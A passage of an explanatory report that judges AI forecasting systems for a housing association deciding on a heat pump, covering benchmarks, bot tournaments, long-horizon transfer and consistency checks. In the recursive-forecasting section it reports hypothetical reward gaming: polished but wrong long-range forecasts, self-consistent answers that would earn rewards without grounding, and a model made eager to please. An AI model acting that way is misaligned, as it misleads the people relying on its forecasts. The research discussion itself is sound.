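These are good reasons to think the benchmark understates what a superforecaster team could do today, but they don't show by how much. The human figure is a median, so it already gets some of the benefit of combining people's forecasts. A commenter on the institute's earlier post complained that comparing one AI with a crowd's median was unfair to the AI, since the median is usually more accurate than any particular member. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which itself combines several models.

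Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment criticizes the July post for not examining whether the leading systems do the same.

It also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did about as well as the market but no better. According to its explanations, the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by forecasting a rate cut with 100% probability when the market probability was in the low 90s. Assuming a market probability of 92%, the extra confidence improved the Brier score by only 0.006, and a 100% forecast would have received the worst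 possible score if the Fed hadn't cut rates.

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 that could settle part of this dispute, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment wants the forecasters to be able to update their answers, and wants questions chosen by decision-makers, with a wider range of horizons. It says that without these changes, a new round will only start the process over.

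### Does anyone beat the market price?

In an August 2026 reanalysis, Dominus tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did better or worse than the market. To allow for so many tests, Dominus applied a standard correction that aims to keep false positives to 5% of all findings. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

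Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were given, but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and slightly harder to beat. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Dominus also compared entries with the older price and found that 204 of the 273 on the published leaderboard (75%) did no better than if they had copied it.

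Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected results deserve attention because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the reanalysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it scored well on many of the same questions.

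The parity claim and the reanalysis can both be right. On market questions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ by only 0.005, while each has a margin of error of about 0.017, so the difference is too small to show which is more accurate. Whether either beats the market is a separate question. An AI could match the superforecasters without knowing much that traders don't, because the market price alone brings it so close to them.

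The institute gave its own test models the same questions with and without the market price. The leaderboard reports results on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect forecasts score 100% and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. By Dominus's calculation, the models typically scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%. These models had no web search, so a full forecasting system should do better without a price than they did. Still, the association's questions about pumps will have no market price, and a leaderboard score earned with one may not show how well a system would answer them.

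A close match with the market price doesn't prove that an AI copied it, since independent research might lead to the same number. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The association could test whether a vendor's system copies market prices by asking it the same questions with and without access to them.

It should also ask for the date of the vendor's score. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The newer questions in the pool were harder for the market, and the institute's adjustment lowered everyone's index. A vendor that compared its April score with the superforecasters' August score would look better than it was.

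### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts because a team of ten professional forecasters answers new questions each season. According to Metaculus, the professionals in spring 2026 had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots (automated AI forecasters) answered in the last 90 minutes. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best results on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast.

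The bots' score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If an event happens after the bots said 72% and the professionals said 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80), or about −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The spring and summer tournaments each lasted about four months.

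| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935 for the gap. The range in the table follows from that p-value if the test was of the usual kind. If the professionals gave 80% to what happened, a score of −20.03 is equivalent to the bots giving it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving it 79.8%.

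The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance, but the further change by summer could easily be noise. The summer results are compatible with either team being several points better, and the p-value of 0.935 does not mean there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal.

Near-parity also holds only for the team of the ten best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. In spring, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 on its own. When Metaculus ranked bots and professionals individually in the summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. An association buying a single system can't assume that it will do as well as that team.

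The bots' best-known success came in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AI systems. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Humans had taken the first two places in the spring Cup.

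The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournaments against professionals. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and according to Astral Codex Ten it has about fifty questions a season, few enough for luck to matter a lot. It also rewards entrants whose forecasts are close to the truth for longest, which should help an AI that can check the news all day. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters an AI in the Cup, compares such results to exhibition matches.

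### What the results justify for a new deployment

The association has good reason to take a leading AI's forecasts seriously on questions that resolve within months and have plenty of public information. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes. The association could never have afforded superforecasters for its 300 audit questions, so a slightly worse AI could still be the best forecaster within its budget.

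But the association's realistic alternatives are the base rate and its own engineers, and no public benchmark compares the AI with either. The engineers have maintenance logs and experience opening up broken compressors. An AI that matches superforecasters on elections and oil prices could still forecast less accurately than these engineers on questions about pumps. So the association needs a skill score on its own questions, even for a system at the top of a leaderboard.

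The association also needs a conditional forecast, since it wants to know what will happen if it buys the new pump. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, though they were working on a better test.

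Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a buyer. Suppose landlords with excellent maintenance teams are the first to buy the new pump. An AI could then correctly predict that few of the pumps in use will fail, even though the same pump would often fail in the association's homes. The institute is studying this kind of problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one decision. The association can't replay its purchase, but it can ask the AI for separate forecasts for homes with different installers, maintenance schedules and water quality.

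If the AI beats both the base rate and the engineers on the audit questions, the association could reasonably use the AI to decide how many spare compressors to stock for the winter. None of these results gives the association a reason to put more weight on the AI's 80% forecast for 2038.

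## What short-run accuracy says about long-run accuracy

The association's audit questions resolve within months, but the pump decision depends on what happens by 2038. The audit is useful for that decision only if short-run accuracy indicates long-run accuracy, a relationship called transfer.

The forecaster that is more accurate over six months might also be more accurate over 12 years, and the size of its six-month errors might indicate the size of its 12-year errors. If only the ranking carries over, the association could learn that the AI is a better guide than the engineers without learning whether 80% is close to right. Public leaderboards can't settle either point yet. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons.

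### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to measure how well short-run accuracy transfers to long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were due to resolve within three years, while others concerned risks by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

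Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which gave these rules an advantage. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

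Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A correction that made every forecast more cautious about change would have improved the hydrogen forecasts and worsened the AI ones.

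The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than the least accurate ones, so short-run accuracy didn't help in choosing between high and low estimates.

This doesn't show that short-run accuracy fails to carry over to long-run questions. The institute correlated short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody can measure long-run accuracy for decades. Suppose two engineers forecast whether each of ten pump models will last 12 years, and both give an average probability of 60%. One gives the higher probabilities to the models that will last, and the other assigns them at random. The first engineer's forecasts are much better, though both engineers are equally optimistic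 on average. Similar beliefs leave less room for a difference in accuracy on a single question, such as whether humanity will go extinct by 2100. If forecasters with good and bad short-run accuracy give the same spread of answers to that question, they will get the same spread of scores whatever happens.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. In addition, 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and would be hard to distinguish from chance.

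There is some evidence that people forecast differently when nobody will check their answers soon. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament barely moved superforecasters or experts towards each other's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing score is more distant. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and should allow the first direct comparison of accuracy at three years and at eight.

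### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

A few long-range forecasts have already resolved. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a base rate calculated in hindsight from the true frequency of change over each period.

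| Horizon | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The groups ranked the same at short and long horizons. Nuclear specialists were more accurate than the others at both five and 25 years, while border specialists had no advantage at any horizon. But the size of the errors changed. Border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

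This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' lead rests on three countries. The horizons also overlap, so anyone who predicted in 1997 that Pakistan would soon test a bomb got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance of doing well, and they say the result came from easy questions in a calm period of history.

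A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out in that time, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score on this question, at 0.85 against 0.73. A hidden design flaw in the pump could likewise make a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary winters rank below the others.

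The association can't measure this kind of decay in its own audit. The forecasters' Brier scores worsened by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on borders. Even the larger one-year change is close to the 0.004 gap between forecasters that took some 4,900 questions to detect reliably. Over 12 years, the two rates would add 0.024 and 0.06 to the Brier score.

Accuracy can also hold steady for years and then fall sharply. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years but only 14% at longer ones. Comparing the five-year and ten-year results would not have revealed the coming drop. Accuracy also varies by subject. The same paper cites a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, of which about 80% were right in computing and communications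 and fewer than half in other fields. Older forecasts can't add much evidence because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many were too vague to score.

### When better models make worse long-range forecasts

For AI systems, even the ranking of forecasters can reverse as the horizon lengthens. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population in games of Freeciv. Models with better scores on general benchmarks tended to make better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a correlation of +0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42).

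To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. More capable models did worse on these (−0.62) but better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash (+0.61). The more capable models were better at spotting exponential growth, and their high-end estimates extended it much too far. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extended the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

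The same reversal appeared in historical US measles data, where the correlation went from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the reversal at 20 weeks, but naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation. The real-world forecasts extended at most four years ahead, so they don't show what happens at 12 years.

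In the Freeciv games, more capable models made worse numerical forecasts at the long horizon but had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions at that same horizon. The yes-or-no questions hid the numerical errors because, when the question is whether the treasury will exceed a certain level, a forecast that is slightly too high counts the same as one that is a million times too high. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a range of possible values as well.

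The association can follow this advice by asking the AI for three forecasts of the number of failed pumps, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the actual number will be no higher. Pump failures could follow the troublesome pattern, accelerating as a part wears out and then levelling off once the manufacturer replaces it. An AI that predicts next winter's failures well might still forecast that failures will keep accelerating for a decade.

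### Why a ten-year backtest doesn't work

A backtest could avoid the wait, but the outcomes could leak into the AI's forecasts. For example, the association could ask the AI to forecast, as if it were 2014, how a pump model launched that year would fare by 2026, but the AI's training data cover most of that period.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes testing a model only on events that happen after its training data end. This remedy limits how far ahead a test can look. If a model's data end in January 2026, a clean test in December 2026 can cover at most 11 months. A clean ten-year test would need a model whose data ended in 2016, when no system like today's existed.

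Researchers can already build such models by leaving later text out of the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, each on about 100 billion words and word fragments. It reports that the models predict text increasingly poorly after their cutoffs, as they should if they haven't seen it. *Introducing talkie* measures how poorly talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, predicts the wording of short descriptions of later events. The error rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of that rise may come from unfamiliar vocabulary, but larger models of this kind could eventually show how forecast accuracy declines over horizons of decades. They would still be different models from the one advising the association, so it is unclear how far their results would apply to it.

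### Rewards that arrive too soon

Long-range forecasts may also be worse because developers have never rewarded a model for getting them right. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four forecasts of the same event, the developers wait for the result, and training then makes forecasts like those with better log scores more likely. Developers can't yet do this for an outcome in 2038. Training on past events in date order doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has already learned about the events just before each one it forecasts, so it practises only short-range forecasting.

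Developers can still reward long-range answers by having a person or another model judge them immediately, but then the reward depends on how good an answer looks. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun imagines a system in 2032 whose training rewarded accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. Its one-month forecasts are better than any superforecaster's. Its three-month election forecast has more polished reasoning than its short-range forecasts, but is wrong in ways its short-range record suggests it could have avoided.

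The example is invented, but it shows why the association's audit could miss such a fault. The audit would test the AI on the same kind of question for which accuracy had been rewarded.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For the pump, with yearly steps, the chain would work like this:

1. In 2026, ask the AI to predict the answer it will give in 2027.
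2. In 2027, ask it to predict its 2028 answer. Reward the 2026 answer according to how close it came to the 2027 one.
3. Repeat every year. In 2037, ask for the chance that fewer than a tenth of the pumps will have failed by 2038.
4. In 2038, reward the 2037 answer according to what happened.

The AI is now rewarded for every answer within a year. The last answer gets the highest reward, on average, if it is the true probability. Each earlier answer, back to 2026, gets the highest average reward if it equals the expected value of the next answer. If the AI gives the answer with the highest expected reward at every step, its 2026 answer is its best estimate of the outcome.

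Suppose the AI's information in 2026 implies even odds that the early winters will go well or badly. The 2027 answer will be 90% if they go well and 70% if they go badly. Answering 80% in 2026 gives a squared error of 0.01 against the 2027 answer in either case. Answering 90% gives an error of 0 or 0.04, which averages 0.02. The AI therefore has a higher expected reward if it answers 80%.

The method depends on several conditions. The final outcome must be real and hard to tamper with, because otherwise any series of answers that agree with each other would earn full rewards. An AI that said 80% every year would look perfect until 2037 even if it had no basis for that number. The AI must also have good reason to expect the developer to keep giving rewards as described, which is hard to expect when the promise runs for 12 years and the product may last only two. Finally, the forecast must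 not affect the outcome much. If a gloomy forecast led the association to service its pumps twice as often, fewer would fail.

Nobody should use the forecasts as a target either. A manufacturer that adjusted its pump until the AI's forecast improved might end up with a pump that only looks durable on the measurements. The method also assumes that the model pursues its reward. Arun says it wouldn't help with a model that training had instead made eager to please.

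Small biases can add up along the chain. If each of the 12 answers is one percentage point too optimistic, the 2026 answer is 12 points too high, and a stated 80% should be 68%, which is below the 70% break-even point. A constant bias adds up linearly like this when the reward is a Brier score, but Arun calculates that it would grow exponentially with a log score. Training should reduce the bias because each step produces an error that the developer can see and penalise.

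Arun reports no experiment. The idea resembles temporal-difference learning, an established method that trains AI systems by adjusting each estimate toward the next one. A commenter on *higher order forecasts* suggested a similar chain for prediction markets, where people also have little incentive to bet on outcomes in 2050. A developer could test the method within a year by splitting 12-month questions into monthly steps and comparing the results with direct 12-month forecasts. Until someone runs such a test, the association has no reason to trust a chained forecast more than a direct one.

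### Where early signs do predict late outcomes

Battery researchers have a similar problem and have largely solved it for some kinds of cell. A battery's cycle life is usually defined as the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to 80% of the original. Measuring it directly can take months or years, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025).

Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, tested 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Using data from only the first 100 cycles, when most cells had lost almost no capacity, their best model predicted cycle life with an average error of 9.1%. It relied mainly on how the shape of the voltage curve changed between the 10th and 100th cycles. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) then used early predictions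 to search 224 fast-charging methods for the ones that made batteries last longest. This took 16 days, compared with more than 500 for testing every method to the end.

More recent work needs fewer cycles. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicted cell lifetimes from 28 physical measurements, half from the first cycle and half from changes over the first 50. Its average error was 9.1% for 123 individual cells, or 91 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000. The error was 6.4% for the average lifetimes of 37 groups, because some individual errors cancel out within a group.

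*Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) studies the "knee", the point at which a battery starts to lose capacity much faster. Measures of the knee correlated at up to 0.84 with the end of a battery's life, and predictions of remaining life became informative within 5 to 20 cycles. *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) reports a 0.73% error after nine cycles of an iron-chromium flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. That error is in predicted voltage and current during charging, so it isn't comparable with a 9.1% error in lifespan.

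These predictions work because the chemical changes that eventually wear out a battery alter its voltage curve early on. Researchers have also run many cells until they wore out, so they can check which early signs predict lifespan. But according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)*, measurements chosen by hand for one kind of battery may not work for another chemistry or under other operating conditions.

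### Questions to ask about a new subject

The table compares a battery, a heat pump and a national border on five questions that help us judge how well short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. The heat pump falls somewhere between the other two.

| Question | Battery cells | The new heat pump | National borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the process behind the late outcome leave measurable early signs? | Yes, in the voltage curve | Possibly, in vibration and power use | Sometimes, but no reliable ones |
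| Has anyone followed many similar cases to the end? | Yes | Only for older models | Few, and each is different |
| Do the new cases resemble the old ones? | Yes, with the same chemistry and use | Uncertain if the compressor is new | Often not |
| Could one event change many outcomes at once? | Rarely in a laboratory | Yes, a design flaw | Yes, a war |
| Can a test shorten the wait? | Yes, by cycling the cells nonstop | Partly | No |

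The more the answers resemble those in the battery column, the more the association can rely on forecasts based on early data. If most resemble those in the borders column, a good short-run record is at best a reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

The association may be able to make the pump case more like the battery case through laboratory testing. If a pump runs for 2,500 hours a year, 12 years of use is 30,000 hours, and a laboratory could run a pump nonstop for that long in about 3.4 years. The test would miss damage that depends on age, such as corrosion, and if it started now, it would finish after the fourth batch had started to be installed. The association should therefore ask the manufacturer whether such a test is already under way and, if so, ask the AI to forecast the results before seeing them.

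## Checking whether the forecasts fit together

The association can also test the 80% forecast with a consistency check, which means asking the AI more questions about the same 12 years and seeing whether the answers are compatible. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the association learns this the same day.

The table lists five common checks. P(A) is the probability that the AI gives to event A.

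| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Implication | If A guarantees B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B) |

To check negation, the association opens a new session and asks the AI whether a tenth or more of the new pumps will fail within 12 years. Suppose it answers 30%. It gave the opposite outcome 80%, so the two probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%. The 30% answer implies a 70% chance of success, which is exactly the break-even point, so the case for the new pump depends on how the association words the question.

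To check implication, it asks for the chance that fewer than a tenth of the pumps fail within 10 years. The AI gives 76%, which contradicts its 80% forecast for 12 years, because if fewer than a tenth fail within 12 years, fewer than a tenth must also fail within 10.

The expected-evidence check uses the first 1,000 pumps. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that no more than ten of them fail in their first year. It puts the chance of success over 12 years at 85% if that happens and 50% if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall chance of success of 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%, not 80%. At 74.5%, the expected gain from fitting the new pump in all 4,000 homes falls from £1 million to £450,000.

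### Asking the questions separately

The association should put each question to the AI in a fresh session, because a system that sees related questions together can adjust its answers to be consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for the probabilities of 14 related events involving a stock's next-day return. The answers contradicted each other when the model got one question at a time, but putting all 14 in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency.

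Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts more inconsistent, especially when the person asking expressed optimism about the stock or mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The association should therefore leave the engineers' 60% estimate out of its prompts.

It should also ask each question several times and average the answers, since some contradictions come only from random variation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search and found that averaging ten runs cut its squared error on the negation check by 76%. Averaging did much less for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer every time to 95% of questions. A contradiction that remains after averaging is more worrying, because it suggests that the wording of the question changes the AI's estimate.

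### Measuring a contradiction

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. The paper treats the AI's probabilities as the prices of bets at an automated bookmaker, where the trader can move each price to a new value. When the question resolves, the trader earns the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one, so the trader profits by moving a price towards the outcome. If the AI's probabilities contradict each other, the trader can choose new prices that make a profit whatever happens. The measure, V, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

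For negation, where the AI gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the formula is:

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

- 0.5 and 0.5: √0.25 + √0.25 = 1, so V = 0
- 0.5 and 0.6: √0.20 + √0.30 = 0.995, so V is about 0.01
- 0.6 and 0.6: √0.24 + √0.24 = 0.980, so V is about 0.04

Doubling the excess from 10 to 20 percentage points makes V about four times as large. V is also more sensitive when probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 90%, which is also 10 points away from 100%, but V is 0.057.

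The pump answers of 0.8 and 0.3 give V = 0.0135. The trader would move the first price to 0.753 and the second to 0.247. If few pumps fail, the trader loses 0.0600 on the first question and gains 0.0735 on the second. If many fail, the trader gains 0.2095 on the first and loses 0.1960 on the second. The net profit is 0.0135 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing when V reaches 0.01, so the AI fails narrowly.

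### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether this measure could stand in for accuracy. They built 15 forecasters from eight language models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Their starting material was 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all with known answers. From these they generated 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each of ten checks, and asked every question separately. (They gave o1-preview only 50 sets per check because it was expensive.)

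The models contradicted themselves often. On the platform questions, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks.

The next table shows the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency, measured by V, and the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
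|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, so each correlation uses at most 14 forecasters. With so few, chance can produce a correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. Only the conditional check had a correlation well above that on both sets of questions.

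The relationship exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, but that is probably not the full explanation. The models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, well below the correlations for the conditional check.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship across 15 newer models. They calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at each model's stated probabilities, with a cap on the total stake. (A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.) The rank correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

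Profits also separated the models more clearly than Brier scores did. The difference in profit was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, compared with 32 for the difference in Brier score. Consistency is therefore a precise measure, but it is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the two are correlated.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on 1,590 prompts each and found that they passed the simple checks almost everywhere. They had more trouble with a harder version of the expected-evidence check, in which they had to infer a hidden cause from records and then average over its possible values. For example, an association might give the AI maintenance logs and ask how likely a batch of pumps is to have a faulty part, and how likely failures are with and without the fault.

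Each of Potash's questions had a known exact probability, so errors could be measured directly. Within each model's answers, larger contradictions tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Consistency checks may therefore help the association identify unreliable answers as well as choose an AI.

Simple checks can still reveal inconsistencies in a recent system's forecasts. Yuan and colleagues found that when single runs of GPT-5.1 with web search forecast both an event and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Those questions required research, whereas Potash's could be answered from the prompt.

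### Consistency at long horizons

A consistency check works as well on a question about 2038 as on one about next week. Paleka and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,000 question sets built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can already use it to compare models' consistency, and in 2028 they can check whether the more consistent models were more accurate.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a small model on the benchmark before and after training it to forecast accurately. The training made the model more consistent on most checks. Contradictions fell by 75% on the conjunction check and 67% on the implication check, but the model became less consistent on the negation check.

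Andrews and Sarkar ran their check on one-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7–0.8% of the stake at each horizon, compared with about 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B on the next day's return. The long-range prompts were also more complicated, because the model had to assume the company would still be listed, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole difference.

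None of these studies has compared consistency with accuracy over a decade. There is still a reason to use the checks on the pump: an AI whose 12-year forecasts contradict each other must be wrong somewhere, however consistency and accuracy turn out to be correlated.

### Common-sense consistency

Forecasts can obey the laws of probability and still be implausible together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, published in 2026, gives the example of an AI that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These forecasts pass the implication check, but they mean that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7 in 8 chance that it invades Austria. The association might similarly get a 20% chance that a tenth or more of the pumps fail, and a 19% chance that a tenth or more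 fail because of faulty fans. These forecasts pass the check too, but an engineer who knows how often compressors fail would object that they leave only a 1% chance of that many pumps failing for other reasons.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested nine AI agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The agents researched them in a frozen copy of the web. A reviewing model then checked each agent's forecasts for implausible combinations and revised them, using only questions that the agent could already have seen. FutureSearch measured inconsistency as how many percentage points, on average, the reviewer moved each forecast.

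The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed revisions of 0.96 points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, though with only nine agents the 95% range runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the Brier score separated 22.

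The result is promising for choosing between AI systems, but the company has a commercial interest in it, and the questions resolved within only weeks or months. The measure also depends on the reviewing model. If that model is a good forecaster, the size of its revisions may partly reflect how much an agent's forecasts differ from a good forecaster's, rather than how much they contradict each other. The association could reduce this problem by having its engineers judge which combinations are implausible before they see who made the forecasts.

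### Whether repairing the contradictions helps

All nine agents' Brier scores improved after the reviewer's revisions, by 0.0003 to 0.0031. Four of the improvements were statistically significant. The less consistent agents generally improved more.

Paleka and colleagues had earlier had less success when they replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's new prices, sometimes repeating the process several times. Forcing the forecasts to be consistent under negation or rewording improved consistency on that check, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks.

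The two methods differ mainly in how they decide which forecast to change. When the pump answers add up to 110%, the trader's formula lowers each by about five points, because it includes no information about which is better. FutureSearch's reviewer can use common sense, so in the Russian example it would raise the 8% slightly and cut the 7% a lot.

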